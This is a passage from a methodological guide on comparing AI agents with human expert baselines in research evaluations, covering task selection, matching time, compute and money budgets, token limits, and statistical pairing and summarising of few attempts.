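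METR also calculated a time horizon for its participants, as it does for models. People who were paid to spend up to eight hours on a task should have a horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because many failures seemed to come from the pay scheme. That seems right, and it means that a model with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily outperformed these people or matched someone who makes a serious two-hour attempt at every task.

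Dropping tasks can hide failures too. METR wrote 71 one-step tasks and removed those that more than one person failed, which left 66. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at these tasks (95%), but the selection must have raised that figure.

If nobody completes a task under the baseline's rules, the evaluator has to drop it or estimate its length. METR estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks for this reason. One HCAST contributor had to recruit a tester for their own task, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester but dislikes the incentive. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. But when the contributor removed all the estimated tasks, the overall trend in time horizons barely changed. Errors in task length matter more for a claim about one agent on one long task.

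### Contractors and maintainers

Even a well-run baseline can mislead readers who misunderstand the word "expert". Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both its maintainers and outside contractors on them. Maintainers graded the work from 0 to 1, where 0.75 meant they could accept it despite small flaws and 0.25 meant it needed changes first. Four of the issues have times for both groups.

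| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 16.2 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 93 min |
| 9-2 (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 13.8 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

The study summarises this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer. The lowest ratio comes from issue 8, where the contractor's work was not good enough to accept, so a finished solution would have taken longer. On the other three issues, the ratio was about 14 or more.

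However, these ratios may not apply to longer tasks. The extra time contractors take varies much less than the ratio does, from 64 to 93 minutes, and looks like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the repository. If a task takes a contractor eight hours, a maintainer would need six hours and 40 minutes if the extra time is fixed at about 80 minutes, but between 27 and 96 minutes if the ratios hold.

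A second check in the same study suggests that learning unfamiliar code adds a fixed amount of time to a task. METR's contractors attempted six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with time estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Four fixes rated at under 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours, within the estimated range. But six tasks is a tiny sample, and some long tasks need knowledge that nobody can pick up in 80 minutes. Issue 8 may be one of them, because the contractor spent almost two hours on it and still fell short.

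On METR's own issues, contractor times predicted the agents' results better than maintainer times did. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the three models tested failed it in every one of about 30 runs. These were 2024 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and newer ones would probably do better. Contractors often struggled because they did not know the project's tools, while the models had trouble with the wider codebase rather than the tools.

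"Expert time" in METR's results therefore means the time of a skilled person without much context. This is a sensible reference point for deciding whether to give a self-contained job to an agent or an outside contractor. It is too lenient for a claim about replacing researchers at an AI company, who know their code as well as METR's maintainers know theirs. Witkin is right to object when readers go from the contractor comparison to the claim about replacing researchers. An evaluator can measure the gap by having a few maintainers do some of the tasks. These should include long tasks, because estimates based on a fixed time overhead and estimates based on a ratio differ most there.

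Maintainers are also useful as graders. On these issues, scores from different maintainers correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors. Maintainers took about 3.5 minutes to grade each solution, and contractors took eight.

### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has five items on baselines, three for reports that include a human baseline and two for reports that do not. Each item has a minimum standard and a higher standard for full credit.

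| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications, including the field of any experts | How the evaluator recruited them, with any likely sampling bias |
| Results | A suitable summary of human performance | Uncertainty, the reason for the chosen summary, and differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and problems during the test |
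| Reason for having no human baseline | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as an estimated cost |
| Substitute for a human baseline | Another way to interpret the score | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The standard draws much of its advice from Wei and colleagues (2025), who reviewed published human baselines and wrote a checklist for conducting and reporting them. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*'s summary of their work, small samples are a common weakness, and some model reports claim a score above the human average without specifying whose scores were averaged. Evaluators also sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes it less comparable with the AI version. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size in advance from the difference the study needs to detect. They also recommend comparable statistics for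 humans and AI, with uncertainty reported for both, and suitable time limits and incentives.

The advice on sample size is hard to follow for research tasks. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% probability takes about 63 attempts in each group, far more than most evaluators can afford. They can still calculate and publish the smallest difference their sample could detect.

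Wei and colleagues' guidance and STREAM overlap heavily on recruitment, testing conditions and uncertainty, but STREAM assesses only how well a report describes a baseline, while Wei and colleagues also advise on how to run one. A baseline from two colleagues of the evaluator could therefore earn full credit under STREAM if the report disclosed everything about them. Disclosure is still useful, and developers have been inconsistent about it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the whole STREAM standard and found that many details appeared in only some of the reports and a few appeared in none.

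The benchmarks that STREAM covers are mostly sets of questions, and its baseline items do not specifically ask about abandoned attempts, how people came to work on particular tasks, or whether times include failures. For long research tasks these can change the result, so a report should disclose:

- whom the baseline stands for, how many different people took part, and how well they knew each task's area and code;
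- how the evaluator recruited, screened and assigned them, and any help they had from task authors;
- the pay and bonus formula, including what people earned if they quit;
- the instructions, tools, practice time and rules on AI use, with every difference from the agent's conditions;
- the number of attempts that people started, completed and abandoned on each task, and the evaluator's reasons for excluding any;
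- human scores and times with their uncertainty, marking which times are estimates and which come only from successes.

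## Matching time, compute and money

A paired baseline needs a rule for how much work an agent may do when compared with one expert attempt. The rule can match the two on time, compute or money. People and agents use these in very different proportions, so matching one usually leaves large differences in the others.

### Five clocks

An evaluator can count effort in at least five ways.

| Clock | What it counts for a person | What it counts for an agent |
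|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Everything from start to finish, including nights and breaks | Everything from start to finish, including waits for the model's servers |
| Active working time | Hours of reading, thinking, writing and checking | Time the agent spends working, with or without its waits for experiments |
| GPU time | Number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they are in use or reserved | The same |
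| Tokens | Nothing, unless the person uses an AI assistant | Text the model reads and writes |
| Total cost | Pay, computing and any AI tools | Tokens, computing and human supervision |

Active time is easy to define for a person but awkward to define for an agent. An agent that starts a six-hour training run and waits for it does almost nothing during the run, but a simple timer counts all six hours. Evaluators should state whether active time includes such waits and whether GPU time includes hours when a reserved GPU sits idle while somebody thinks. GPU time usually should include those idle hours, because nobody else can use the GPU then.

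A token limit also needs to specify which tokens count. An agent typically sends its history back to the model at every step, so the same text counts as input many times. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. At that ratio, a limit of 10 million total tokens allows only about 172,000 written tokens. The study matched its systems on written tokens, including hidden reasoning, because most of the total tokens counted for teams of agents would have come from rereading the same prompts.

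Total cost is the only measure that covers everything, but evaluators can easily leave out the cost of the people who supervise the agent. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked on neural network designs for about ten weeks and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. During its active phases, a researcher also supervised it for one to two hours a day. If there were 50 such days and the researcher's time cost $150 an hour, supervision would cost $7,500 to $15,000, compared with about $6,000 for the GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The paper sensibly does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

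### Why equal hours are not equal effort

Agents write code much faster than people. In RE-Bench (Wijk et al.), agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as experts did. Neev Parikh, a co-author of the benchmark, said in an interview recorded in December 2024, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, that experts made little progress in the first two hours because they were reading and getting to know the problem. The models often wrote a first solution within three minutes.

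Writing experiments quickly helps much less when they are slow to run, because a training run takes equally long whoever starts it. Suppose an expert needs an hour to write each experiment and an agent needs six minutes. If the experiment then runs for one minute, the expert's cycle takes 61 minutes and the agent's takes seven, so the agent completes almost nine times as many experiments in the same time. If the experiment runs for two hours, the cycles take 180 and 126 minutes, and the agent completes only 43% more. An evaluator can therefore favour agents by choosing tasks with short experiments. This may partly explain why both models in RE-Bench beat all nine experts at speeding up a small GPU program, which takes little time to test.

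In the ten-week project on neural network designs, about 90% of the elapsed time was spent on training or waiting for GPUs, so even an agent that did the rest of the work instantly would have needed about nine weeks.

People also sleep, and may leave a training run going overnight, which adds to their elapsed time and GPU time but not their working time. An agent can work through the night, and an evaluator can start 20 copies of it at once. The nearest human equivalent is to hire 20 experts, who each have to read the instructions and who differ in skill.

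### One expert attempt on different clocks

An invented example shows how much it matters which hours are counted. Over 72 hours, an expert works actively for eight hours and leaves one GPU training unattended for another 14. The expert's time costs $150 an hour and the GPU $2.50 an hour. The GPU is in use or reserved for 8 + 14 = 22 hours, so the attempt costs 8 × $150 + 22 × $2.50 = $1,255. One agent run takes 10 hours, uses 9 GPU-hours and costs $82.50, including $60 for tokens.

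| Matched on | Expert attempt | One agent run | Agent runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | 8 hours | 10 hours | Less than one |
| GPU time | 22 GPU-hours | 9 GPU-hours | 2 |
| Elapsed time | 72 hours | 10 hours | 7 in sequence |
| Money | $1,255 | $82.50 | 15 |

Tokens are missing from the table because this expert used none, so there is nothing to match.

Extra runs matter if the evaluator keeps the best one. If each run independently has a 10% chance of beating the expert, the chance that at least one run does so is 19% with two runs, 52% with seven and 79% with fifteen, even though the agent and the expert are the same throughout.

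The numbers in the last column also depend on whether waiting time counts and whether runs happen in parallel. If the agent spent seven of its ten hours waiting for training, and the evaluator left those hours out, matching on active time would allow two runs instead of less than one. Matching on elapsed time allows seven runs only if they happen one after another. In parallel, 100 copies could finish within ten hours for $8,250, so a match on elapsed time also needs a limit on the number of copies.

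When the match is on money, the number of agent runs allowed per expert attempt depends on wages and on the task. If the expert charges $50 an hour, the match allows five runs instead of fifteen. If both sides use eight GPUs at a time instead of one, the expert's attempt costs $1,640 and an agent run costs $240, so the match allows six runs. As computing makes up more of the total cost, the number of runs approaches the number allowed by matching on GPU time. Cheap restarts therefore give agents a large advantage on tasks that need little computing, but a much smaller one on large training runs.

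### RE-Bench: equal hours, split into several attempts

RE-Bench compares people and agents by total time per task. Its seven environments are open-ended engineering tasks. The goal is faster code in two of them, a lower loss (or a good prediction of one) in three, and a model that gives better answers in the other two. People and agents start from the same working solution, on the same kind of machine, with up to six high-end GPUs, and can score their progress as they go.

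The human baseline consists of 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. In 24% of them, the expert matched or beat the reference solution, which had often taken the task's author several days. The agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024.

| Total hours per task | Human score | Agent score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Progress after two hours | Best run within the two hours | Best agent scores 4 times as high |
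| 8 | One eight-hour attempt | Best of, for example, 16 half-hour runs | People narrowly ahead |
| 32 | Best of four people, eight hours each | Best of, for example, 64 half-hour runs | People score twice as high |

An agent's eight hours could be spent on one long run, four two-hour runs or 16 half-hour runs, and only the best run counted. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that 16 half-hour runs did much better than one eight-hour run for all of these models, which tended to get stuck repeating their first approach. Most agent solutions scored close to zero but a few were excellent, so more runs gave an agent more chances at a high score. If the evaluators had allowed only a single eight-hour run, the human lead at eight hours would have been wider.

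This seems a fair way to use eight hours, because every run counts toward the total, not just the best one. Parikh makes the same point. But this approach relies on a score that identifies the best run without extra work. If the task were to write a research paper, someone would have to read 16 papers to find the best one, and their time should count toward the agent's total.

The human score at 32 hours is an estimate, because nobody worked that long. The researchers repeatedly drew four people from those who had attempted a task, took the best score in each group, and averaged the results. Each of the four had to learn the task from scratch, whereas one person working for 32 hours would do so only once and could build on earlier results. But taking the best of four people favours whoever happens to have the right background. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the result at 32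 hours is better read as a comparison with a small group of experts working separately.

The two-hour result probably understates what people can do in that time. Participants had signed up for eight hours, so their two-hour scores come from the first quarter of a longer attempt, while the agents' short runs were complete attempts. Participants had time to spend two hours reading, but with a two-hour deadline they would probably have tried a quick improvement first. Experts had also made so little progress by then that even a modest agent score would be several times theirs.

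METR chose to match time mainly because it was simpler. Parikh said that if the team had matched money instead, it would have wanted to vary spending on compute and labour separately, since people cost much more per hour than the agents' tokens. That is hard when every extra data point requires another day of an expert's time.

### PaperBench: timesheets over four weeks

*PaperBench* measured something between active and elapsed time. Eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning tried to replicate four papers, with three independent attempts per paper. They worked part-time within a four-week window and kept timesheets. Hours when an experiment ran unattended, such as overnight, also counted as work.

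On this clock, the expert in the invented example would log 22 hours, eight at the desk and 14 of unattended training. That is a reasonable match for an agent whose timer runs while it waits for experiments. The clock still leaves out the nights and weekends between sessions, when a participant may have thought of a better approach.

The comparison agent used o1, a model released in December 2024. It ran for 36 hours in a scaffold that did not let it stop early, and the researchers graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. The agent was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours. On the three papers where the human attempts lasted long enough, people scored 41.4% at 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6%.

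The human figure leaves out some of the effort behind it. After the first week, the researchers extended only the best of the three attempts on each paper and used the best attempt as the expert score, so the 48 hours cover only that attempt. If the other two participants had each logged 12 hours before they stopped, the total would be 72 hours. The o1 scores, by contrast, are averages over three runs. Under Parikh's rule that the effort of all attempts must be counted, the point where people overtook o1 should come later than 24 hours. How much later is unclear, because o1's curve was so flat that longer runs might have added little, though fresh starts could have helped it.

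Matching on money would have changed the comparison further. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 in model calls. *PaperBench* uses $100 an hour as a hypothetical rate for expert graders. At that rate, 48 hours of an expert's time would cost $4,800, as much as 12 such runs. The true cost is lower because some of the 48 hours were unattended, but an expert would probably still have cost several times as much as a single run.

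*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, lists the *PaperBench* result and the finding that agents lead only at short budgets among tests that researchers ran once, on models from 2024 and 2025. Both benchmarks are good examples of how to match effort, but because the models are now old, the points at which people overtook agents are weak evidence about today's agents.

### Token limits and measured ability

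Even when humans have a sensible time limit, a tight token limit can make the agent look worse than it is. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents had to build simulations of electrical circuits. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, one agent passed in only 1 of 48 runs because it used up its tokens before it wrote anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed in 32 of 62. The energy used per solved task also fell by a factor of at least eight, because fewer runs produced nothing.

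The best recent evidence on current practice comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. Six models from 2025 and 2026 received much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They could also submit several answers, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right. None of the benchmarks consists of AI research tasks, but some, like research, require long stretches of work with tools.

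| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
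| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the limit, which assumes that the gain is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. McFadyen and colleagues describe TerminalBench as having little room for improvement beyond its usual limit, but they raised that limit by only 37%. Per tenfold increase, the gain on TerminalBench was almost as large as the gain on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

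These gains are rough estimates. They vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample has only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam may also be too high, because the study treats the benchmark's usual limit of 64,000 output tokens as a limit on all tokens. Even so, a ten-point gap can decide whether an agent appears to match an expert.

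The benefit of a larger budget also depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they did not. People and agents therefore need the same feedback for a fair comparison. RE-Bench did this by letting both score their progress.

A time limit also limits how many tokens an agent can use, and that number differs between models. TerminalBench allows up to 3.3 hours on a task. McFadyen and colleagues converted this into tokens by taking the median number that models had used by then, which was 7.3 million. A model on faster servers uses more tokens in the same time, so it has more chances to correct itself. *PaperBench* partly addressed this by excluding the time agents spent retrying failed calls to the model.

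Equal token limits also affect models differently. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models that, with no token limit, averaged between 4,844 and 18,099 tokens per question. Tighter limits lowered their accuracy at markedly different rates. An evaluation that sets the same low limit for every agent therefore partly measures how briefly each one reasons.

An agent that reaches its token limit would not necessarily do better with a higher one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens on a set of cybersecurity tasks, but much larger budgets barely improved its success rate. Agents can also stop far too early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), one agent misread a shortened file, processed 49 items out of millions and declared itself finished with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens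 left. Other agents in that study improved substantially once the researchers removed the limit.

The simplest check is to raise the limit and see whether the score moves. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

If an agent scores 60% at half the token limit and 62% at the full limit, its score grows by 2 / 0.301, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat growth below 1 point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points from the last doubling, as a sign that the curve has levelled off. A research evaluation with ten tasks could not detect a change that small, but it can show whether doubling the budget turns several failures into successes. If it does, the original score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

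Evaluators also have to decide how to divide a given number of tokens among runs. At the highest token limits, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models tended to gain less, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. Many short attempts helped the agents in RE-Bench but could lower a newer agent's score, so an evaluator should try both arrangements on a few practice tasks before choosing one.

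Readers often cannot tell what limits an agent worked under. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these five benchmarks and found that 69% did not state a token limit, 77% did not state a time limit and 93% did not state a cost limit. They recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing models at matched budgets. In a study with a human baseline, this means plotting the agent's score against its budget, even if there is only enough money to test humans at one time limit.

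### Choosing the clock from the claim

A good rule is to match humans and agents on whichever resource is scarce for the people who would act on the claim. A company deciding whether to hire an expert or use an agent cares about cost. A laboratory with a fixed number of GPUs and many experiments to run cares more about what each achieves per GPU-hour.

| Claim | Match on | Also report |
|---|---|---|
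| The agent does this job more cheaply than an expert | Total cost | Wages, GPU prices, failed runs and supervision |
| Agents would finish the research sooner | Elapsed time | The number of copies running at once |
| The agent makes better use of limited computing | GPU time | The number and type of GPUs |
| The agent achieves as much as an expert in a working day | Active time | Whether waiting for experiments counts |
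| The model can reach an expert's score at all | No match; raise the agent's limits until its score levels off | What the agent used in total |

A comparison matched on cost should count computing costs for both people and agents, as *TasteVal* does in its cost figure for expert runs. Evaluators can also repeat the comparison at several budgets to estimate an expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as people given the same money. Cost and elapsed time both matter for a claim about replacing research labour, because a cheap agent that takes three months is a poor substitute for an expert who takes a week.

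Tokens are rarely the right unit for limiting effort when comparing AI agents with people. A token limit is useful as a safety stop, which the evaluator should set high enough that it seldom decides the result. Tokens are also useful for comparing one agent with another.

The evaluator also has to choose between one pooled budget and several separate ones. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents try to improve AI models, charges every service to a single budget. The agent can check its balance at any time, and even a training run in progress stops when the money runs out. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), whose agents build evaluations, sets separate limits of three hours, $100 for the agent's own model calls and $100 for testing.

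A pooled budget suits a claim about cost, because each side can spend the money however works best for it. In the invented example, the expert spends 96% of the budget on labour, while the agent spends 73% on tokens. Separate limits make it easier to see which resource ran out, but the tightest limit determines the result. If the evaluator applied all of the expert's limits to the agent, the agent would run out of active time after eight hours, with more than $1,100 unspent.

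Recording all five clocks takes little effort, and it lets the evaluator work out later what each side had achieved at any smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, recommends this method because it uses the same runs for every budget, so luck doesn't create differences between them. The method works less well if people or agents would have planned differently with less time, as the experts in RE-Bench probably would have. Agents may also plan around a limit. In the study of circuit simulations, an agent that was told its remaining budget used that information to stop in time. A few real attempts at the smaller budget would show how much such planning changes the results.

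Choosing the main clock in advance keeps the evaluator from picking the one with the most striking result. The evaluator should also report results on the other clocks whenever they could change the answer. In the invented example, one comparison is enough if the agent beats the expert within its first eight hours, because it then wins on every clock, or if it still trails after 15 runs, because it then loses on every clock. If the agent first beats the expert on its third run, it loses on active time and GPU time but wins on elapsed time and money. The evaluator should then report all four results, because reporting only one would make it possible to truthfully name either side as the winner.

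## Pairing scores by task and summarising few attempts

A research evaluation might have two or three human scores and six agent scores on each of eight tasks. How the evaluator combines these scores can decide whether people or agents appear to be ahead.

### Taking the difference on each task

In a paired baseline, humans and agents attempt the same tasks, so the evaluator can take the difference between their scores on each task and average the differences. An invented example with four tasks shows why this helps.

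| Task | Human | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The scores range from 0.10 to 0.90, mainly because some tasks are harder than others. An evaluator who treated the two columns as unrelated samples would dismiss the gap of 0.10 as noise, since swapping one hard task for an easy one can move an average by more than that. But people lead on every task, by between 0.05 and 0.15. The variance of a difference shows the effect of pairing:

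Var(H − A) = Var(H) + Var(A) − 2Cov(H, A)

H and A are the human and agent scores on a task, and the covariance, Cov(H, A), measures how much they rise and fall together. In the example, the variance of the difference between the scores is 0.0967 + 0.1083 − 0.2033 = 0.0017. Dividing this by the number of tasks and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical error in the average difference. It is 0.02, but would be 0.23 without the covariance term.

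Pairing helps less when people and agents find different tasks hard. If both sides' scores vary equally, pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a share equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a reduction of a third for this case, but its formula gives a half.) On the seven *AppSci-Bench* tasks described earlier, the average human score and the agent's mean have a correlation of about 0.80. The agent trails by 0.04 on average, with a standard error of 0.13 without pairing and 0.06 with it. Even with pairing, a 95% interval runs from the agent trailing by 0.18 to it leading by 0.10.

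Pairing cannot remove the differences between the people who happened to get each task. In *AppSci-Bench*, the two people on a task scored 0.17 apart on average, and such differences account for about 40% of the variance that remains after pairing. Hiring four people per task instead of two would take 14 more attempts and lower the standard error only from 0.057 to about 0.051. Using those 14 attempts on seven more tasks of the same kind would lower the standard error to about 0.040. However, the new tasks would also take time to make, and Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of theirs took 30 hours to design and build.

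### Mean, median, percentile or best attempt

Suppose five experts attempt one task and get normalised scores of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Human reference | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | What would one of these experts, picked at random, achieve on average? |
| Median | 0.3 | Does the agent beat a typical expert? |
| 80th percentile | About 0.7 | Does the agent beat most experts? |
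| Best attempt | 1.5 | Has the agent reached the highest score that any of these people reached? |

An agent that scores 0.4 beats the median but falls below the mean, which would be only 0.25 without the expert who scored 1.5. The mean is still the right choice if the value of the work rises in proportion to the score, because an occasional excellent result is then part of what a client pays for. With only two experts, the mean and the median are equal.

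Estimating high percentiles of expert performance takes more people than most evaluators can hire. If five experts are a random sample of their field, there is a 59% chance that none of them belongs to its top tenth.

The best attempt is easy to compute, but how high a bar it sets depends on how many people tried. The best of two randomly chosen people is, on average, at the 67th percentile of the population, and the best of six is at the 86th. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best attempt from at least two experts on each task, which sets a higher bar than the average expert would but probably a much lower one than the best researchers in the field would.

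Working times need a different average because a few people take many times longer than the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses the geometric mean. For times of two and eight hours, this is four hours, while the ordinary mean is five. The geometric mean also predicted the models' success better than the ordinary mean did. In an analysis of its time-horizon method, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Under the same assumptions, averaging two people's times narrows this to a factor of about two.

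### Best of two against best of six

Using the best attempt creates a bias when the two sides have different numbers of attempts. Suppose people and agents are equally able, and their scores follow the same normal distribution. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine learning agents, gives the expected highest of k scores, in standard deviations above the mean:

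e(k) = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

Here φ(z) is the normal density at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a score falls below z. The product k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) is the density for one of the k scores landing at z while the others fall below it. The result is 0.56 for two attempts and 1.27 for six.

| Human reference | Agent result | Apparent lead between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | None |
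| Best of two | Mean | People, by 0.56 standard deviations |
| Best of two | Best of six | Agent, by 0.70 |
| Mean | Best of six | Agent, by 1.27 |

Because the same bias appears on every task, adding tasks does not remove it and only makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong answer.

Comparing best scores also favours the side whose scores vary more. If human and agent scores have the same mean, but standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, the best of two people is on average 0.17 above that mean, while the best of six agent runs is only 0.13 above it. People then appear ahead despite having fewer attempts.

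The simplest remedy is to compare means. If the claim concerns best results, the evaluator can compare the best of k runs for each side, using the same k, without discarding any runs. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-k from any larger number of runs. For k = 2, the estimate is the average of the higher scores from every possible pair of runs.

Suppose two people score 0.4 and 0.7, and six agent runs score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. The mean is 0.55 for people and 0.50 for the agent. The agent's best-of-two score, which is the average of the higher score in each of the 15 possible pairs of runs, is 0.67, compared with 0.70 for people. People are therefore slightly ahead on both measures. Comparing the best person with the average run would increase their lead to 0.20, while comparing the best person with the best of all six runs would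 put the agent ahead by 0.30.

Comparing six agent runs with two people's attempts can still be fair if being cheap to rerun is one of the agent's advantages. METR describes picking the best of several runs as one strategy for getting good work out of an agent. All six runs then count towards the agent's budget, as in RE-Bench. METR also recommends telling people and agents the budget and the scoring rule. This matters for best-of-k because somebody who knows that only their best result counts can take more risks.

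### Resampling tasks and attempts

To estimate the uncertainty in an average difference, evaluators often resample their own data, a method known as the bootstrap. With eight tasks it works like this:

1. Draw eight tasks at random from the eight, allowing repeats, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, do the same with its human attempts and its agent runs.
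3. Recompute the average difference.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The first step accounts for the possibility that other tasks might have given a different answer, and the second accounts for luck within a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* adds an earlier step that draws whole families of similar tasks.

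More runs per task cannot make up for having few tasks. Suppose the true human–agent gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation T, and repeated runs on one task vary with a standard deviation R. Leaving aside noise in the human scores, the standard error with n tasks and m runs on each is:

standard error = √((T² + R²/m) / n)

If T and R are both 0.3, running eight tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.150. Running each task six times lowers it to 0.115, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 0.106, which still leaves a 95% interval of about ±0.25. Running 32 tasks once each would give a standard error of 0.075 and take 32 runs in total, compared with 48 for eight tasks run six times each. The interval that Jaffe and Sherburn report for their best model, 1.15 to 4.37 around an estimate of 2.3, is about as wide as one should expect from only seven tasks.

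Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when comparing two language models, noise between runs is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions, so averaging more runs greatly reduces the total noise. The noise from the choice of tasks, T, is probably larger when one side is human, because people and models differ more in what they find hard than two models do. If the claim covers only the eight tasks, T drops out of the formula and extra runs are worth paying for.

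METR's results can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. When METR later left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because of a handful of tasks from RE-Bench.

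With so few tasks, the bootstrap interval may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks of right-or-wrong questions and found that intervals from both the bootstrap and the usual normal formula missed the true value too often. For eight paired differences, resampling only the tasks gives an interval more than a fifth narrower than one from Student's t distribution, the standard correction for small samples. Resampling the attempts as well widens it somewhat. Evaluators should also compute the t interval and report whichever is wider.

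Similar tasks make a score less certain. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 mathematics problems from either 100 templates or ten. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. Resampling whole templates improved the confidence intervals, but with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. The textbook formula for grouped tasks multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Eight tasks in two groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5, therefore carry about as much information as 3.2 unrelated tasks.

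### Failed, abandoned and rule-breaking attempts

An average also depends on which attempts the evaluator counts. Suppose two experts finish a task with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and a third gives up after three hours with a score of 0.1. The human mean is 0.5 with the third attempt and 0.7 without it. For a claim about what experts achieve in a day, the average should include the abandoned attempt, because anyone who hires an expert also risks the expert giving up. If an attempt fails for a reason like a server failure, the evaluator should repeat it, whether a human or an AI made the attempt. The evaluator should decide which failures justify a repeat before seeing the scores.

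If a failed task scores zero, the geometric mean across all tasks is also zero. For one of their measures, Jaffe and Sherburn replace the zero with 0.01 when none of a model's runs on a task beats the weak solution. A model that matches the experts on seven tasks and fails the eighth then gets 0.56. With 0.001 it would get 0.42, so a report should state the replacement value.

When two of the models refused one of the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. They then rescored every model on the other seven tasks, and the two models' results barely changed. This check is necessary because a model could otherwise rank higher just because it refused a hard task. Treating refusals as missing data is reasonable for a claim about ability, but for a claim about whether an agent will complete a job, a refusal counts as a failure.

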